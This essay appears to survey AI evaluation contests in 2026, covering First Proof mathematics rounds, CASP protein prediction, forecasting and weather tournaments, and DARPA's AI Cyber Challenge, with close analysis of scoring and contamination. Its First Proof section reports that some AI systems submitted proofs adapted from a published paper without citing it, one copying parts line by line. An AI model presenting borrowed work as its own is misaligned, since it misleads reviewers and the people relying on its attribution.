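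The referees mostly agreed about whether a proof worked. On ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem, one referee wanted minor revisions and the other called it essentially flawless. On its solution to the eighth, they debated between major revisions and rejection. That solution relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature, and after a long time the referees concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Neither disagreement changed whether the solution passed. Even so, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system a score of "six or seven", because some answers fell near an unclear threshold.

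That threshold concerns correctness, and a pass does not mean a journal would accept the paper. Three systems passed the second problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them didn't cite his paper, and one followed parts of it line by line, including the labels. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately if a person had submitted it.

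First Proof screened out problems that current models could solve in half an hour, which makes the test harder than a random sample of short research problems. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, which makes the test easier than much of research, where nobody knows whether a short proof exists. This design can't support the headline of *Nature*'s report on the round, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The human score was guaranteed to be ten out of ten because the organisers only accepted problems that their authors had solved, sometimes after months of work.

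The round also excluded the strongest systems, because First Proof admitted only models that any member of the public could use. This ruled out Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models. OpenAI was the only large company to enter. Anthropic gave money to the project but did not submit a model. The rule makes sense for a project meant to tell mathematicians what they can use, but it means the June scores don't measure what the laboratories had in private. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős.

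### The October benchmark

The third round introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by saying it had no solution than by submitting a wrong one. Expert time is the scarcest resource in such a test, and in June the referees had spent much of theirs on wrong answers that were presented confidently. Referees also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so that a correct but plagiarised proof would not look like a full success.

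ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost in June. Together, the five systems solved all ten. Citations had improved but were still patchy. First Proof reports that the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Anthropic entered this time, with a harness called Siege built on Claude Opus 5.5. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege left some problems unanswered, which the new marking scheme encourages.

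The rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model could be due to chance, and the October problems may have been easier or harder than the June ones. First Proof could check whether the difficulty had changed by giving each new set of problems to one system from the previous round. At June's prices, running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro again would have cost little more than $100, although the referees would have had ten more proofs to read.

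### From contests to research

Contest scores are a poor guide to how well a particular model will do at research. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, lists MathArena's results for two models beside its own:

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, a school contest | Final answer | 100% | 100% |
| HMMT February 2026, a school contest | Final answer | 98.5% | 95.5% |
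| ArXivMath June 2026, drawn from research | Final answer | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| TCSAlgBench | Proof | 18.1% | 4.5% |

The tests use different scoring methods, so the exact size of the drop means little. But most of it comes between the last two rows, where the task changes from answering research questions to proving research results. The two models also look identical on the easiest contest but have very different scores on the proofs.

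Das reported that Kimi K3 scored full marks on the olympiad problems in July, but in October a system built on it failed every First Proof problem. Reviewers judged that system generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Either lenient marking or leaked solutions inflated the July result, or a model can solve olympiad problems and still be nearly useless on short research problems.

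Contests have been a better sign of where the field was heading. Google's systems needed two or three days to solve four olympiad problems in 2024, and within a year two companies had solved five in exam time. Major open problems began to be resolved with AI in 2026. The unit distance conjecture was resolved in May, and in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he found with Claude Fable 5. In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and many regard it as the central problem of number theory. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* points out that Lean certified the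 result before a complete human-readable proof existed. No panel of referees could have graded it in two days, as First Proof's panel did with its submissions.

These proofs show that AI can do such things, but not how often it succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that costs and human guidance often go unreported. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of new results on open problems in October 2026, is a partial exception. *On mass-produced math*, by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems attempted. OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Lean had certified 42% of the results, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and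 repaired fourteen.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems under controlled conditions, with a budget of $300 per problem and using Lean to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 each, so a larger budget probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Other possible reasons are that OpenAI used an unreleased model and that Bloom had picked the 68 problems partly for their difficulty.

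## Contests whose answers do not exist yet

All of First Proof's problems had written solutions before any system saw them, and written solutions can leak. A prospective test avoids this risk by having entrants submit their answers before events or laboratory experiments establish the correct ones. Epoch AI points out that this makes contamination impossible, because no model can have trained on the outcome of an event that hasn't happened.

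Researchers who don't want to wait for answers often run a backtest, in which a model "predicts" past events that happened after its training data ended. Several claims that language models beat expert forecasters rest on backtests, but the answers can easily leak to the model. A search for old news can return a page that someone updated after the event, and the model may have trained on data from after its stated cutoff.

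### How CASP keeps its answers secret

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a biennial contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. CASP (2026) describes the procedure for its seventeenth round:

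1. The organisers ask laboratories which structures they expect to publish soon. The laboratories agree to keep their data out of papers, preprints, databases and conference materials until the prediction phase ends. In return, they can co-author papers about the round.
2. CASP releases the sequences, in 2026 from late April to the end of July, and teams submit predicted structures.
3. The laboratories hand over the atomic positions they have measured.
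4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. They may not enter the parts of the contest they judge, and entrants may not send them queries directly.
5. CASP publishes every prediction and score. Teams that don't describe their methods cannot speak at the conference.

Some of these answers exist before the deadline, because a laboratory may already have solved its structure. But the answers are spread across many laboratories, each holding one or a few, so a leak from one would compromise only its own targets. By CASP's count, laboratories supplied about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, or roughly 80 per round.

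The main score for single proteins is the GDT (global distance test), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of a prediction is within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of it within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100)/4, or about 84. A loose end that points the wrong way lowers the GDT by only a few points, but it could ruin a score based on the average squared error.

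### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold. On the hardest targets, those with no known relative to copy from, AlphaFold had a median GDT of 58.9, against 52.5 for the next team. AlphaFold won clearly, but its predictions were still too rough for most biological uses.

Two years later, a redesigned AlphaFold achieved a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87 on the hardest ones. John Moult, CASP's co-founder, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results, since two laboratories measuring the same protein also get slightly different results. DeepMind announced "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology".

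Biologists largely accepted the result within days, months before DeepMind published its paper or code. The organisers had chosen the targets and other scientists had done the scoring, so biologists didn't have to trust DeepMind's choice of test. CASP also had a quarter of a century of results on similar tasks, which showed how unusual the jump was. The experimenters, who were best placed to object, had the correct structures themselves.

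Andrei Lupas, an assessor at the 2020 CASP protein-structure prediction contest, ran what amounted to a check for cheating. He used a membrane protein from a microbe whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have been leaked. Lupas had spent about ten years trying to determine the structure, and his team had X-ray data but couldn't interpret them. AlphaFold's prediction fitted the data, and the team had the structure within about half an hour.

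The contest confirmed DeepMind's claim about accuracy but supported only a narrower version of its claim to have solved the problem. Most of the targets were single proteins in a single shape, and later rounds showed large gaps on other kinds of targets.

### CASP after AlphaFold

In 2022, entrants predicted the structures of protein complexes far more accurately than before, mostly with methods built around AlphaFold. The next round, CASP16 in 2024, drew more than 100 research groups, which submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the folding of single protein domains "nearly solved", because every target's overall fold was predicted correctly by at least one entrant. In other areas, CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau.

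The CASP organizers also used the 2024 round to test a newer claim, that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA as well. They reported that deep-learning methods were usually no better than classical ones, and that both failed badly when no similar structure was already known. These results refute the claim as of 2024. Predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets, which matter for drug design, were another major failure.

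CASP17 therefore concentrated on the failures. Under the rule of thumb in its call for targets, CASP probably doesn't want a structure if AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system, can already model it well. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it means that average scores from 2026 will understate how well these systems do on ordinary proteins.

CASP scheduled the results for release one day before its conference in Rome in late 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The information comes from the Tianjin centre itself. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best candidate, so its success doesn't identify which underlying model is strongest. First place also doesn't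 show that anyone can now predict immune complexes well, because it only means that the team did better than the other entrants.

Google DeepMind has mostly stayed out of the contest since 2020. It did not enter in 2022, and in 2024 an academic group entered predictions from the public AlphaFold 3 server. 毛 and 杨 mention no DeepMind entry in 2026, although their report covers only one team. The company still has ties to the contest. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, sits on CASP's advisory board, and a STAT news report that boboviz (2025) reposted on a forum describes a one-time gift from DeepMind to fund CASP for about a year. The gift creates a possible conflict of interest, though the separation between organisers, laboratories and assessors would make it hard for a donor to influence a score.

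### Scoring a probability

Forecasting tournaments apply the same design to news events and compare AI systems with human forecasters. Entrants give probabilities, which organisers often grade with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. If the bank cuts rates, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

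Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% raises the expected score to 0.20.

### ForecastBench

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench partly because developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' accuracy. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices. The leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

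The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the organisers announced, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from this group. Cassi AI's system did best, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The Institute cautioned that the results fit parity better than outperformance.

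A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The AI systems answered different questions, up to two years later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

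Good Judgment also objects that entrants may be copying market forecasts. ForecastBench gives them the market price from ten days before the deadline, and in an earlier test GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Entrants in a prospective test can't see the outcome in advance, but they may still see other people's forecasts.

Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that an entrant who simply submitted the price it was shown would have scored about 70.9 on the market questions in August 2026. Three-quarters of the leaderboard scored no better. The organisers' own simple bots scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both below the score for copying. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6. Both scores are well above the copying score, which suggests that Cassi and the superforecasters each added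 something beyond the price.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score had fallen by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. The index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. A company that compared its own score from one month with the human score from another could therefore appear to be ahead when it wasn't.

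### Metaculus's bots and Pros

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a better human comparison because its people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions between January and April, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of them. According to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts hidden from the bots. It also chose the bot team's ten members by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, so lucky guesses on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

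The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half.

Metaculus compares the teams with the logarithmic score 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. For example, the bots score −20 if they gave 50% to outcomes that the Pros gave 61%.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
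|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.0* |

*Calculated from the published p-value.

Wilson (2026) published the summer result on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. It is a tie for practical purposes, but the data are also compatible with a real advantage of five or six points for either side.

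The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. In the spring, nine of the ten had done so, although such rankings of individuals are noisy.

The bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. On 20 August they held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the company behind one of the leading bots, compares these results to exhibition matches because they are less rigorous than a head-to-head contest. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) nevertheless cites the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. The best systems do seem to roughly equal top humans, but there is little evidence that they beat them, and the one live contest between selected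 teams doesn't support that claim.

These results also measure complete systems more than the models inside them. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring, mostly around OpenAI's models. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which all use one simple prompt, came 18th.

### The AI Weather Quest

Weather forecasts can be checked against thousands of outcomes every week. In August 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, launched a contest for AI forecasts of the weather three to four weeks ahead. At that range, the details of today's weather are almost no help in making a forecast.

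ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* describes the contest's weekly routine. Each Thursday, teams submit global forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each place, they assign probabilities to five bins, from unusually low to unusually high, each containing a fifth of past observations. ECMWF publishes the scores on day 37.

The baseline is climatology, which assigns a 20% probability to every bin. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* uses a relative of the Brier score that also accounts for how many bins away a forecast was. It then rescales the score so that climatology gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. A negative score means that the team's forecast did worse than climatology.

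A system called MicroDuet won the first season, from September to November 2025, on every variable and at both forecast ranges. Its makers' paper, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), reports that the system beat 34 teams and the physics-based models of six government agencies, even after those models were corrected for known biases.

This is a success for AI, but one that relied on physics-based models. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the AI Weather Quest*, found that the most accurate approach that season was to use machine learning to correct those models' output. After two seasons, ECMWF reported that the clearest gains over physics-based models were in rainfall, and that beating climatology was still difficult. More teams have beaten climatology since. By March 2026, 42 teams had entered 74 models, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation*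 (2026).

ECMWF enters its own contest and also produces the weather record used to score the forecasts, which could favor its own entries. MicroDuet's sweep of the contest suggests that any such advantage was small.

In most comparisons between rivals, a developer can be accused of running the competitor's model badly. The archive of entries avoids this problem because it holds forecasts that the rival teams submitted themselves. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), for example, compares ECMWF's system of the same name with the Chinese model FuXi-S2S using the forecasts that China's weather service had submitted to the Quest.

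### Slow answers and missing entrants

Prospective tests are slow to produce results. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new system to its main leaderboard, so that enough questions resolve to make the system's rank fairly stable. Metaculus's spring tournament stopped taking forecasts in April, and Metaculus published the full analysis on its site in September. The tournament's best single-prompt bot ran on GPT-5.1, but by September OpenAI had released GPT-5.6. CASP is slower still, with two years between rounds. A customer who has to choose a model this month can therefore learn from these contests only how good last year's models were.

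Organisers can shorten the wait by asking about the near future, but this changes what they measure. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Skill at predicting next month's share prices may not carry over to a five-year forecast, and testing that prospectively would take five years. Some useful questions never get an answer. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, a forecast nobody can score if the Democrats lose.

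The design suits few subjects because it needs a steady supply of outcomes that arrive soon, leave little room for dispute and are unknown to every entrant. Protein structures, weather, elections and prices qualify, and new software bugs provided a similar supply for the Konwinski Prize. Legal advice and claims that a chatbot will refuse to help with a weapon don't produce such outcomes.

Developers can also decline to enter, and one that has already won has the least reason to enter again. After 2020, another CASP win would have added little to DeepMind's reputation, while a loss would have made news. ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, so a company can see how it ranks before deciding whether to mention the result. Other people can enter a released model without its developer. Metaculus runs dozens of released models itself, and CASP entrants outside DeepMind could submit AlphaFold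 3's predictions. But when only a developer's staff can use a model, a contest can't test the developer's claims about it unless the developer enters.

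## DARPA challenges

DARPA runs its challenges to bring about new technology, whereas forecasting and weather contests measure technology that already exists. The agency picks a task that no current system can do, offers a prize large enough to attract teams, and stages the trial in public. DARPA describes this "Challenge model" as a way to drive innovation through competition.

The trial also checks claims as a by-product, because a team that says its system works has to demonstrate it on a task someone else designed. But DARPA is not neutral. It has spent public money on the technology and would like to announce a success, so its headline figures need the same scrutiny as a developer's.

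### Cars, hacking machines and dogfights

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles qualified, and the best one drove less than eight miles. In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's vehicle won $2 million. The 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air force base, where vehicles had to drive about 60 miles in traffic. Six of the 11 vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's entry won.

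Waymo began as a Google project staffed partly by veterans of these races. It opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the general public in October 2020, thirteen years after the urban race. The races had confirmed that a vehicle could complete one course on one day, but a taxi company needs to know how often its vehicles will crash over millions of miles.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final of August 2016, seven machines attacked each other's software and repaired their own without human help. The organisers had made the task easier than real hacking. According to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), the programs ran on a custom operating system with only seven system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then finished last against 14 human teams in the annual hacking contest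 at DEF CON, a security conference.

In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program had two large advantages. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position at every moment, while the pilot had to search through a virtual-reality headset. It also relied on head-on gun attacks, which pilots' training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The trials showed that the program could win in that simulator, but they did not test claims about real combat.

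### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA asked teams to build "cyber reasoning systems", which find and repair security flaws in software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, contrasts the simplified programs used in DARPA's 2016 challenge with AIxCC's targets, which were real open-source projects of the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on.

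The fullest account comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper). They studied the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database of results. Many of them belong to Team Atlanta, which won, and others come from two other finalists and from the company that ran the competition. They are therefore well informed but not disinterested. The final worked roughly like this:

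1. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that no language model could have seen them in training.
2. They sent each system a task automatically. In some tasks the flaw could be anywhere in the project, and in others it was in a recent change to the code.
3. The system submitted proofs and patches. A proof is an input that makes the software crash or misbehave, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw.
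4. It could also judge 13 alarms from other security tools, five of them false, and bundle together the submissions that concerned the same flaw.
5. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs and checked that the software still worked.

A patch earned 3 to 6 points and a proof only 1 or 2, because a patch saves the software's maintainers more work. A correct judgement of an alarm earned up to 1 point. A bundle could earn or lose up to 7 points. Points fell over time, so a patch worth 6 at the start of a task was worth 3 at the end.

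Wrong submissions only slightly reduced a team's total for that task. A team lost about 6% if half its submissions were wrong, and about 13% if 60% were wrong. (These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions.) A volunteer who has to read one bad patch for every good one would probably want a heavier penalty.

### The finalists

Seven of the 42 entrants advanced from the semifinal and received $2 million each. For the final, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored part lasted about 143 hours, during which nobody could intervene.

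Every team used fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one crashes it. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), the teams disagreed about whether AI should replace such tools or supplement them. Theori built its system around language models with a lot of autonomy. Trail of Bits broke the job into small, fixed steps and used cheaper models for some of them. Team Atlanta ran many methods side by side, including eight patching agents. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing to find flaws, while Fuzzing Brain had AI write more than 90% of its code.

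| Team | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Share of patches correct | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 |
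| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

(The numbers of correct proofs and patches are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. They leave out duplicates.)

### Why the published rates differ

In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel. Together the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). They also found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite3.

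A year later, the finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney gave the rates as 77% and 61%, because DARPA then believed it had planted 70 flaws. The competition's administrator later reduced the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68% without any additional successes.

DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), introduced another mistake. It states that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 flaws they patched were 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they found.

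These rates count a flaw as found if any of the seven teams found it, but a hospital would probably run only one system. Team Atlanta's system, the best of the seven, found about 68% of the planted flaws and patched about 49%. *PatchIsland*, a paper on the team's patching software, reports a higher patch rate of 72% (31 of 43 flaws), apparently because it counts only flaws the team had found.

The patching rate rose from 25% in the semifinal to 68% in the final partly because the rules changed. In the semifinal, a team's patch counted only if the team had proved the flaw itself, while in the final the organisers also accepted patches for flaws that only another team had proved. The projects and budgets also changed, and developers had a year to improve the language models.

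DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task is hard to reconcile with the results. Carney reports total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, of which about 430 were correct, so each correct submission cost about $830. DARPA probably counted duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

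A success could also be as small as correctly judging an alarm. Dividing the total spending by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives a cost of about $8,300 per flaw. That may still be cheaper than hiring experts, but DARPA's comparison with bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) would look much less impressive at that price.

The count of real flaws has changed too. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11, and noted that maintainers had found and patched one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues now count 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones because nobody put them there for the systems to find.

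### What decided the scores

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounts for most of the gap between the teams. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout the final, while Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. The most likely cause was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its compiled test files took up about a terabyte, enough to fill the disks of a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Lacrosse's system stopped working after its main scheduling computer ran out of memory.

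42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many planted flaws as Team Atlanta, the winner, but came sixth because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its patch points. Team Atlanta's system also failed silently on every task from one Java project. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, recalls discovering a serious one-line error in the system six hours before the deadline.

Strategy also affected the ranking. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the penalty, it would have come second and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

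A low score in this final is therefore weak evidence that a system lacked the ability to find or patch flaws. Carney, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the scoreboard did not accurately represent the teams' potential or even their current capability.

To find out how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues later tried some simple methods on all 63 under laboratory conditions:

- Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of them. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C, a language whose memory errors tend to cause crashes, but only 4 of the 23 in Java.
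- A minimal AI agent that searched the code and wrote patches fixed 31.
- Anthropic's Claude Code fixed 33 with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model.

These tests were easier than the final, because the patching agents received a proof of each flaw and didn't have to manage dozens of tasks at once. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying these simple methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

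### How much the language models contributed

Language models mattered a lot in the competition, although Fisher, the director of DARPA's information office, recalls that many specialists expected the traditional tools to win. The teams found 54 planted flaws, 22 of which ordinary fuzzing could not find. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage over fuzzing to the models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system had information about which part of the code had changed.

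Some of these flaws appeared only when the software received a valid file of a complicated type, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form. Random changes to a file almost never produce such a file, but a language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short program that generates one.

All seven teams also used language models to write patches, but Team Atlanta concluded that traditional analysis remained essential. Fuzzing by itself could find more than half the planted flaws, so the systems' results can't all be credited to the models.

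Nobody has measured precisely how much the language models contributed to each system's performance. That would require running each system with and without its models under the same conditions, which Zhang and colleagues judged too expensive. Teams that spent more on models tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that more spending would have helped, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring.

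The patches often had faults that automatic tests missed. In the laboratory, experts read the two patching agents' patches that had stopped the crash and passed every check, and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were faulty. Some hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and others broke a feature. The finding applies only to those two agents, though Georgia Tech (2026) summarised it as one about "AI-generated patches" in general. Zhang and colleagues put the rate for the more accurate finalists at 16% to 21%.

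### What the released systems found afterwards

The finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes, and all seven did. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the competition's cloud service, which no longer existed, and Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues had some reason to emphasise the problem, since they were presenting their own platform as the remedy, and Trail of Bits had already released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. But when Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to their platform, it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

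DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this phase in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the data-storage tool Redis, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. This is good evidence that the technology was useful outside the contest, but weaker evidence of full autonomy, because the teams chose the targets and could modify their systems and check the results.

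Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use it. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US Department of Health and Human Services, but had to build a new system because the devices' software was available only in compiled form.

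### Which claims the challenge tested

The final confirmed DARPA's central claim that autonomous systems can find and patch flaws in large, real software projects. It did so only for flaws that a test input can trigger, in software that comes with test programs for feeding it inputs. The organisers excluded five projects from the scoring because those projects lacked such programs. The final supports a narrower claim about cost, since $152 was not the cost per distinct success.

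The competition mostly did not test claims by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their own models. The three companies donated model credits and technical support but did not enter. Teams mixed several companies' models with fuzzers, code-analysis tools and thousands of lines of their own software, so the scores can't be attributed to any one model. Carney lists three OpenAI models as Team Atlanta's most used, yet about two-thirds of the team's spending on models went to Anthropic.

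A claim that a model could not help find unknown flaws in real software would have been easier to test, since finding one such flaw with its help would have refuted it. Someone would still have had to check that the model contributed, because a fuzzer might have found the flaw alone.

### How far models have moved since

Two later experiments separate the model's effect from the system's more clearly. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of the winning Team Atlanta, tested ten combinations of general coding tools and February 2026 models on the final's 63 flaws. The best combinations patched about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code with the older model. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of tool. About 20% of the best agent's patches passed the automatic checks but were wrong.

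The 45 is not directly comparable with the 43 flaws that all the finalists together patched, because the 2026 agents received an input that triggered each flaw. The comparison with the older Claude Code result is fairer because the experimenters used the same setup for both.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the top three finalists' systems with newer models on 213 patching tasks in C and C++. They chose flaws whose cause lies away from the point where the program crashes. They also altered the code so that a memorised patch would not work, and checked whether each patched program still behaved correctly.

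| System | Model | Stopped the original crash | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
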